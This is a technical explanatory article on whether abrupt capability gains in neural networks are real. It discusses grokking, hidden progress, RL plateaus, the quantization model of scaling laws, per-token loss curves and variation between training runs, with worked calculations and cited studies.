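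*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a different cause from the two-weight model. In a simplified linear network, weight decay can create a barrier around a poor solution. The network stays there until random variation between batches pushes it over the barrier, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate. If this happens in practice, the network may make little gradual progress during the wait. But Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so their networks grokked without any variation between batches.

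### Hidden progress

With these measurements, critics of emergence can now reply that only the loss changes suddenly, while the network makes gradual, hidden progress during the plateau. Barak and colleagues showed this for parity by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily while loss and accuracy were flat. The measure behaved differently when they trained a network on random labels, so it doesn't just record that weights move during training. Naidu and colleagues found similar evidence when they detected carry bits in a network whose loss was still flat.

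In a Windows on Theory post, Barak compares the parity result to Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that abrupt scores can become smooth under another metric. The similarity is only partial, because in parity learning the answers don't improve during the plateau even by a continuous metric, and the gradual change is visible only inside the network.

The drop in loss is therefore real even if hidden progress precedes it, but it need not have a sudden cause. In the two-weight model, the loss falls by only 2 percent in the first 2.3 time units, while each weight grows tenfold. Someone who saw the weights go from 0.01 to 0.03 to 0.1 at equal intervals could extrapolate that they would reach 1 at about 4.6 time units, in the middle of the drop.

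Such a forecast requires knowing what to measure. If we may choose any internal quantity, we can probably always find one that changes smoothly. Nanda and colleagues therefore ask for measures that change before the sudden improvement and are causally linked to it. Gopalani and Hu's attention measure meets this standard best, because changing the attention changed the length of the plateau.

Most progress measures are also available only in hindsight. Researchers usually work out how the finished network solves the task and then go back to earlier checkpoints, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. Nanda and colleagues needed to know the five frequencies before they could track them. Barak and colleagues' measure doesn't require knowing the secret bits, but a language model learns thousands of things at once, and the largest weight change could reflect any of them.

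### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce a plateau for another reason. A language model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that earn a reward more likely. If the model never solves a problem, it gets no reward to learn from.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a single parameter θ determines the pass rate p through the usual S-shaped logistic function, and that training follows the slope of the average reward. Both the slope and the effect of θ on p are equal to p(1 − p), so:

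dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Raising the pass rate from 0.1 percent to 10 percent takes about 1,000 time units, but raising it from 10 to 90 percent takes only 27. A model that starts at 1 percent reaches 10 percent in about 95 units, and one that starts at exactly zero never improves. Training methods used in practice often rescale the rewards, which changes these numbers.

In reinforcement learning, an all-or-nothing reward can itself cause the plateau, because the model learns from the score. A benchmark score doesn't affect the model, so replacing exact match with partial credit changes only the graph.

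*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a similar pattern occurs in a theoretical setting where a model is trained on problems of several lengths. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind described above.) At each new length, the reward stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly until the model has mastered the problems. During the plateau, most rewards come from lucky guesses that reach the right answer despite mistakes along the way, so these rewards teach the model little about how to solve the problem.

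*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports such jumps in real language models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters, plateaued for a long time and then improved sharply on a set of symbolic programming puzzles, and did so again on writing code that simulates bouncing balls. Nemotron-14B showed the same pattern on another set of puzzles. In one of the Qwen runs, performance later collapsed. Despite the paper's title, these jumps aren't grokking in the original sense, because they are in the score on the training problems.

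The paper presents these results as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new strategies instead of only strengthening what the model could already do. The curves aren't enough to establish this, because they show the full-pass rate, which gives no credit for a program that passes most of its tests. A pass rate that looks like zero may also be one in 10,000, in which case reinforcement learning could be making a rare success common. Sampling many more answers from checkpoints on the plateau, as PassUntil does, would help show whether the model was already succeeding occasionally.

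## How can the total loss look smooth while parts of it drop suddenly?

Pretraining loss is an average over all tokens, so a sudden improvement on a rare kind of token hardly changes it. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain skill, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1 between two checkpoints. The total loss then falls by only 0.0004, which nobody would notice on a plot. If one token in ten depended on the skill, the total would fall by 0.4, which would be easy to see. The induction-head bump is visible in the total loss because induction heads affect predictions on many tokens.

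### How small steps add up to a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth scaling law may consist entirely of sudden gains. Their model rests on three assumptions:

1. Knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A piece might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a network either has it or doesn't.
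2. Networks learn the most useful pieces first, so scaling up adds further pieces from the same list.
3. The frequencies with which the pieces help to predict a token follow a power law. The k-th piece helps on a share p_k of tokens, proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

In the simplest version, each token depends on one piece, and learning that piece lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. After n pieces, the average loss is:

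L(n) = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose piece is still missing. For large n, it shrinks as n^(−α). If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, and the loss minus a falls as N^(−α), which is the usual scaling law.

With α = 1, the shares are proportional to 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all k is about 1.645, so the first piece removes 1/1.645, or 61 percent, of the reducible loss (the loss that learning every piece would remove). The tenth removes 0.01/1.645, or 0.6 percent. Michaud and colleagues measured a much smaller exponent, 0.083, in six Pythia models, so the table gives both cases.

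| Piece | Removes (α = 1) | Left afterwards (α = 1) | Removes (α = 0.083) | Left afterwards (α = 0.083) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 61% | 39% | 7.9% | 92% |
| 10th | 0.6% | 5.8% | 0.65% | 78% |
| 100th | 0.006% | 0.6% | 0.05% | 65% |
| 1,000th | 0.00006% | 0.06% | 0.004% | 54% |

With the measured exponent, each piece removes only a little of the reducible loss, and a network needs about 2,400 of them to remove half of it. The late steps would still be too small to see on a logarithmic axis, since even with α = 1 the hundredth piece removes only 1 percent of the loss that remains at that point.

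The model takes it for granted that each piece arrives suddenly. The need to learn several parts together is one possible reason.

### Tasks with known pieces

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data they had built to fit it. They combined 500 sparse parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network had to compute the parity of three secret bits out of 100, and extra input bits indicated which task to do. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss followed a smooth power law.

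The results only roughly matched the theory. A task ten times rarer should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took about 6.5 times as long. The loss therefore fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 for training steps instead of 0.29. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it does not show that language has the same structure.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured how much averaging over 64 parity tasks smooths the loss curve. The fall in total loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall on the median task. The model tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

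Frequency alone can't explain how long a task takes to learn when tasks build on each other. Minniti and colleagues therefore model learning time as proportional to a task's difficulty divided by its frequency, where difficulty depends on what the network already knows. They tested this with pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task depended on the answer to its "parent". When child questions were 1.1 times as common as parent questions, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, apparently by finding a way to answer them directly.

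*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides another test of what determines the order of learning. They trained a transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. The network learned the short ones first, whereas it should have learned all ten lengths at about the same time if frequency alone set the order. The total loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, which supports the idea that the mix of tasks determines the shape of the total loss curve.

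*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues concede that a hierarchy might make more sense. The power law can still hold without independence, however. Minniti and colleagues derive one from a hierarchy in which specialised skills are more numerous than basic ones but individually rarer.

### Loss on single tokens

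Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on about 10 million tokens of real text. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. On most, it improved at several sizes. The researchers call the first kind monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. They published extreme examples of both but did not count how many tokens had an abrupt drop in loss.

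Several of their results fit the simple model poorly. If each token had one loss before its piece arrived and another afterwards, the losses should have clustered around two values, but they didn't. The model also predicts an exponent of α/(α+1), or 0.077, for loss against training steps, whereas the Pythia runs gave exponents between 0.037 and 0.06.

Polygenic tokens can explain the missing clusters, but they also make the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small steps can reproduce any falling curve. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete. They add that a smooth underlying process could be the simpler explanation.

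They acknowledge that even the abrupt examples could be noise, because they had only one training run at each model size. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) partly address this worry in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, which tracked the loss on a million tokens across five training runs. The loss on individual tokens often changed suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent between runs. But they included rises as well as falls, and they occurred during training, not between model sizes.

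The share of tokens that improve over a stretch of training can be fairly small. *Rho-1* (2024), a paper on choosing which tokens to train on, sorted about 320,000 tokens by how their loss changed. The loss fell notably on 26 percent, stayed low on 51 percent and rose on 12 percent. These categories compare levels of loss, so the tokens whose loss fell may have improved suddenly or gradually.

Wang and colleagues ran the largest test, with more than 110 training runs. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token:

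loss at time t = final loss + drop / (1 + exp(λ(t − τ)))

Here τ is the midpoint of the fall and λ is its sharpness. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the midpoints roughly followed a power law over training. When the researchers lined up the curves at their midpoints, the average shape was similar for tokens learned early and late. They reconstructed the slope of the total loss from this shared shape and the distribution of midpoints. The same method worked when they plotted the curves against the amount of training data or against model size. For model size, they used 60 models with about 400 million to 6 billion parameters.

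This is good evidence that the timing of gains on different tokens largely determines the shape of the total, but weaker evidence that the gains are abrupt. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-curve to every token, whether or not it had a step, and an S-curve with a small λ is a gentle slope. If the exact shape of each fall hardly affects the total, we can't tell how sharp the falls are from a good match to the total.

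The appendix shows 50 token curves with localised drops, but the researchers chose examples with a strong signal. Like Michaud and colleagues, they don't report what share of tokens changes abruptly. They did release the curves for a million tokens, so others could calculate that share once they had agreed on how steep a drop must be to count as abrupt.

### Breakthroughs along particular directions

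If a token depends on several skills, even its own loss curve may hide sudden gains. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split each token's loss further. Training moves a network through a space with one dimension per parameter, and any movement in that space is a sum of movements along chosen directions. Their method, POLCA, estimates how much each direction contributes to the change in a token's loss:

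contribution ≈ (slope of the token's loss along the direction) × (distance moved along it)

The researchers chose directions in which the overall loss curved most strongly at successive checkpoints. For each token and direction, they added up the contributions over training to get a curve, then grouped tokens with similar curves. The full method also corrects for curvature.

They tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. The total loss levelled off after about 1,000 steps, so they counted a breakthrough as hidden if it came after that. They also checked whether any group consisted mainly of digits that need a carry from the column to their right.

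| How they split the loss | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Not split | 51% | 0% |
| By individual parameters | 79% | 1.9% |
| Along random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| Along high-curvature directions | 97% | 35.5% |

About half of all tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so the unsplit loss didn't separate these from the digits that don't. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that correspond to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

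The actual loss on the same groups of tokens stayed comparatively smooth during these breakthroughs, because a drop along one direction is only part of the change in loss. The breakthroughs are therefore not sudden improvements in prediction. They resemble the hidden progress that researchers have found during plateaus, except that here the internal measure, rather than the loss, changes abruptly.

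### Can grouping create a step?

Grouping tokens after seeing their loss curves can produce a sudden drop from noise alone. Suppose the losses on 1,000 tokens drift at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each change between checkpoints. The 50 tokens whose losses fall most between checkpoints 20 and 21 fall by about 1.0 on average. Between other consecutive checkpoints, their average loss typically changes by only 0.07, so a plot of this group would show a sharp drop at checkpoint 21.

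Two of Kangaslahti and colleagues' choices also favor finding breakthroughs, though less directly. For each direction, they discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, which removed an average of 2,361 out of 5,000 in the arithmetic test. They also defined a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most. Even a gentle curve has such a moment, so the 35.5 percent figure describes when the groups changed, not how sharply.

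The low figure for random directions suggests that grouping alone doesn't produce late breakthroughs. The control is incomplete, though, because 50 random directions among more than 9 million capture almost none of the network's movement. The carry result is better evidence that the groups are real, since the method had no information about carries. But random directions also produced a group with 90 percent carries, so finding a skill doesn't depend on finding a late breakthrough. A stricter test would form the groups in one training run and check whether the same tokens change together in another.

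Michaud and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, assuming that similar gradients mean similar internal mechanisms. Some groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. The quantization model predicts that group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the parity data, where they had set the exponent to −1.4 themselves, the same method gave about −1.1, so the method can't confirm the prediction with any precision.

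A smooth total loss also gives no evidence of whether individual abilities jump or grow smoothly. Imagine 100 equally common kinds of token, each with a loss of 4. In one model, the loss on a different kind drops to 2 at each of 100 checkpoints. In another, the loss on every kind falls by 0.02 at each checkpoint. Both models' total loss falls from 4 to 2 in the same straight line, although only the first model's abilities jump.

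## Do jumps between model sizes reflect every training run or only some?

Most plots of ability against model size show one training run per size. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed pretraining, gives the usual reason: repeated runs take too much compute, and the researchers preferred to use their compute for tuning.

Training runs of the same size can turn out differently, so one run per size may not show how the mean score changes with size. Suppose each run either learns a task and scores 0.9 or fails and scores 0.1, and the share of runs that learn it rises from 20 to 50 to 80 percent across three model sizes. The mean score then rises evenly, from 0.26 to 0.50 to 0.74. Someone with a single run at each size would see only 0.1 or 0.9 each time. The table gives the probabilities of the possible results.

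| Pattern across three single runs | Probability |
|---|---|
| One leap from 0.1 to 0.9, at the middle size | 32% |
| One leap from 0.1 to 0.9, at the largest size | 32% |
| No change | 16% |
| A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 at some point | 20% |

Almost two thirds of such series show a clean jump, and two labs could easily disagree about where it happens. A few extra runs help only a little, because the standard deviation between runs at the middle size is 0.4. The mean of three runs therefore has a standard error of 0.23, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 64 runs. Reporting the median doesn't help, because the median jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when the share of runs that learn passes one half.

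### Hundreds of runs on addition and counting

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained enough small transformers to see the full distribution of outcomes. In their main task, the model adds long numbers and writes the answer backwards, with hints that mark matching digits. It trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on 40-digit numbers. In a second task, the model counts from one number to another. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. Both tests measure whether the model has learned a rule that still works on longer problems.

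The researchers used 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. For addition, they varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer in six-layer models, and the depth from 1 to 12 layers in models with eight heads per layer. These models have roughly 0.3 to 40 million parameters, by the usual rule of thumb of 12 × width² parameters per layer.

None of the smallest addition models could handle 40 digits. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group, and the high-scoring group grew with model size. The most common score therefore jumped at a particular size, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs with at least 20 percent exact match also rose gradually, as did the mean score of those runs, except between two and three layers. These shares are well measured, since with 200 runs a share near one half has a standard error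 of only 3.5 percentage points. A sharper change could still occur between the sizes tested.

The paper opens with two counting curves, one that jumps and one that rises almost in a straight line. Zhao and colleagues picked these extremes from 250 seeds by taking the one with the highest emergence score (the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used on BIG-Bench) and the one with the highest linearity score. The curves therefore show that both shapes can occur, but not how often. Zhao and colleagues also note that the same seed gives unrelated starting weights at different model sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

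The high-scoring group appears abruptly, at two heads per layer or at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task, well below the size at which most runs succeed. The counting results support a minimum, because one-layer models of every width were nearly perfect at the trained length but all failed at length 60. The evidence from addition is weaker. If one run in 1,000 succeeded at some smaller size, 200 runs would still have an 82 percent chance of including no successes. The appendix also lists two-layer addition models among those whose runs split most clearly, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold at three layers.

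On the counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the four-layer models got wider. Successful runs kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded at some of the larger widths. A plot with one run per size could easily have shown the ability disappearing in a larger model.

### The loss on the weakest token

Exact match could create two groups by itself. On a 40-token answer, per-token probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 give scores of 1.5, 67 and 96 percent, so runs spread fairly evenly over this range could bunch up at the two ends of the scale. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the models with a continuous error:

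error = (1/n) · Σₓ maxᵢ L(x, i)

Here n is the number of test examples, and L(x, i) is the cross-entropy on the i-th token of answer x, given the correct tokens before it. The error is the highest token loss in each answer, averaged over the examples.

The score uses the highest loss on any token because wrong tokens are rare even in runs that fail. If a model has a loss of 3 on one token of a 40-token answer and 0.01 on the rest, its mean loss is only 0.08, but the wrong token still makes the whole answer wrong. The maximum measures the loss on the token that decides an exact match, without applying an all-or-nothing rule. If no token's loss changes by more than 0.01, the maximum can't change by more than 0.01 either, even if a different token becomes the worst one.

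Under this error, the addition runs still formed two groups at the same model sizes as under exact match. In the counting task, the failing group was more spread out but still visible in the models that had split most clearly. The split also remained when the researchers replaced the highest loss with the lowest probability on any token.

This answers the exact-match objection, but a continuous scale can still stretch one region and squeeze another, which can add or remove a peak in a distribution. Only an empty gap between the groups would remain on every such scale, and this is difficult to check because the paper's loss curves are smoothed. The maximum also doesn't reflect progress on the rest of the answer. A failing run may get most of the sum right but lack a method that works on every digit.

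### Language models with new last layers

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would be very expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead took the open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with up to 80 sets of random weights per mixture.

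With 5 percent MMLU in the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. With 10 percent, they split into one group near zero and another at 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, all 80 scored around 25 percent or higher. Guessing a letter scores 25 percent, so a model near zero isn't giving valid answers. The groups differ mainly in whether they learned the answer format, and much less in what they know.

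The runs still split into groups when measured by cross-entropy on the answers. A statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution for the 10 percent mixture (p < 0.001), and cross-entropy in the 5 percent mixture showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy. The distribution of training loss across runs had only one peak, so the failing runs had not trained badly overall.

At 10 percent MMLU, every 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as guessing or better. This fits the idea that larger models learn more reliably, but the researchers trained the larger model for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two, so size was not the only difference. The original Qwen models could also already answer MMLU questions, and relearning a skill after losing two layers may depend on chance more or less than learning it for the first time.

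A third experiment did train models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so the question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" begins with "Does". A model that always moves the first auxiliary begins it with "Doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules, but the test questions fitted only the correct one. Most three-layer models scored around 70 percent. The six-layer models applied one rule consistently, and most scored 100 percent, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

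In this task, the odds of success sometimes changed abruptly. When Zhao and colleagues varied the share of other training sentences that favor the correct rule, mean accuracy across seeds jumped from near zero to about 80 percent once that share reached 10 percent.

### Partly a matter of luck

According to the metric-artifact argument, a jump should become a gradual rise when the score is continuous. In these experiments, a single series of runs across model sizes can still jump, because some models can do the task while others of the same size can't, and the two groups remain separate in the loss. Giving partial credit doesn't remove this difference.

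If only some training runs learn a task, the model size at which a published series jumps depends partly on luck. A smaller model may have been able to learn the task but had an unlucky start, so the jump doesn't establish the minimum size needed. The published LaMDA and GPT-3 curves have one model per size, so they can't show how much of their jumps is due to chance.

A forecast would then need both the probability that a run learns the task and the score of a run that does. If the probability changes smoothly with model size, researchers could in principle estimate the trend from small models, but they would need many training runs. At a size where 1 percent of runs succeed, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

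The odds of success may rise smoothly with size because a larger network has more chances of a lucky start. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, trained two-layer networks on sparse parity from a fixed set of examples, with 50 runs for each combination of width and dataset size. Wider networks could succeed with fewer examples. The researchers describe width as a parallel search, in which a few hidden units happen to start with weights that let them find the secret bits from little data. If each unit has a one-in-1,000 chance of such a start, the chance of at least one lucky unit is 10 percent in a network with 100 units and 63 percent in one with 1,000. Raising that chance from 10 to 90 percent would take a 22-fold increase in width.

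Edelman and colleagues also proved a limit on the chance that a noisy version of gradient descent succeeds. For the hardest choice of secret bits, this limit is roughly proportional to parameters × training steps × examples, so a network that is short of all three can succeed only by luck.

### Repeated pretraining

Full pretraining runs vary much less than these small models, at least in their benchmark scores. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each on 210 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the starting weights.

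| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.1 points |
| MMLU, full-text format | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.1 points |
| MMLU, letter format | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.9 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 1.8 points |

The standard deviation across runs on HumanEval is about three problems. If half the runs had scored 10 percent on a benchmark and the other half 90 percent, the standard deviation would have been 40 points.

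Other studies found somewhat larger differences between runs, but no split into two groups. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, and a wider spread of 1.6 points on the grammar test BLiMP. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, warns that random differences can move benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

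These models are mostly too weak to test the claim about emergence. All of Allen-Zhu's models stayed at chance on a simple two-step reasoning task about birth years, and Madaan and colleagues' ten models were still close to guessing on MMLU in the letter format. When the researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its accuracy and its probability for the correct answer both jumped at around 800 billion tokens. After that, it did better in the letter format than in the full-text format, which supports the suggestion that the sharp rise in MMLU scores partly reflects learning to answer by letter. But this was a single run, and nobody seems to have repeated pretraining at this scale often enough to learn whether other seeds would jump at the same point.

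Estimating the variation between training runs from the last checkpoints of a single run takes less compute, but it would miss a split of runs into two groups. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between runs also varied more between the last checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order), so the researchers propose using checkpoint variation as a stand-in. This works for ordinary noise, but a run that has settled into one of two groups would fluctuate only within that group.

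### Equal scores, different abilities

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide the largest set of repeated runs, with ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. On several harder tests, including ARC Challenge, every model was at chance.

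The individual answers were less consistent across runs. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's κ, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a four-option test where random guesses agree a quarter of the time, this means two runs give the same answer on about 63 percent of questions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-token probabilities instead. Runs with different seeds diverged early in training. Runs of larger models became more alike again later, while runs of smaller models never did.

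Benchmark scores can therefore be stable even when what each run learns depends a good deal on chance. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each needing a separate skill that a run has a 50 percent chance of learning. The standard deviation of the total score between runs would be only 1.6 points. Real runs agree more than the runs in this example, which would have a κ of only about 0.1 on a four-option test. But if some runs learned a particular skill and others didn't, the average score could easily fail to show it.

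*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such splits in Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of the same five sizes. In one task, the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. Some runs of the smaller models never learned this, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds. In the runs shown, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints, normally 1,000 steps apart.

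The researchers tested the cause by copying attention patterns from the checkpoint after the leap into the one before it. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the missing probability in the earlier model. This is evidence from ordinary pretraining that runs can differ in whether and when they acquire a skill, and that the change is abrupt on a continuous metric.

The skills are elementary, though, and each main result comes from a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, the same model learned to answer them at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. They limited one comparison to runs that could copy on every prompt, which left only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter models. All ten had solved the original prompt, but the other three apparently failed on at least one of the others.
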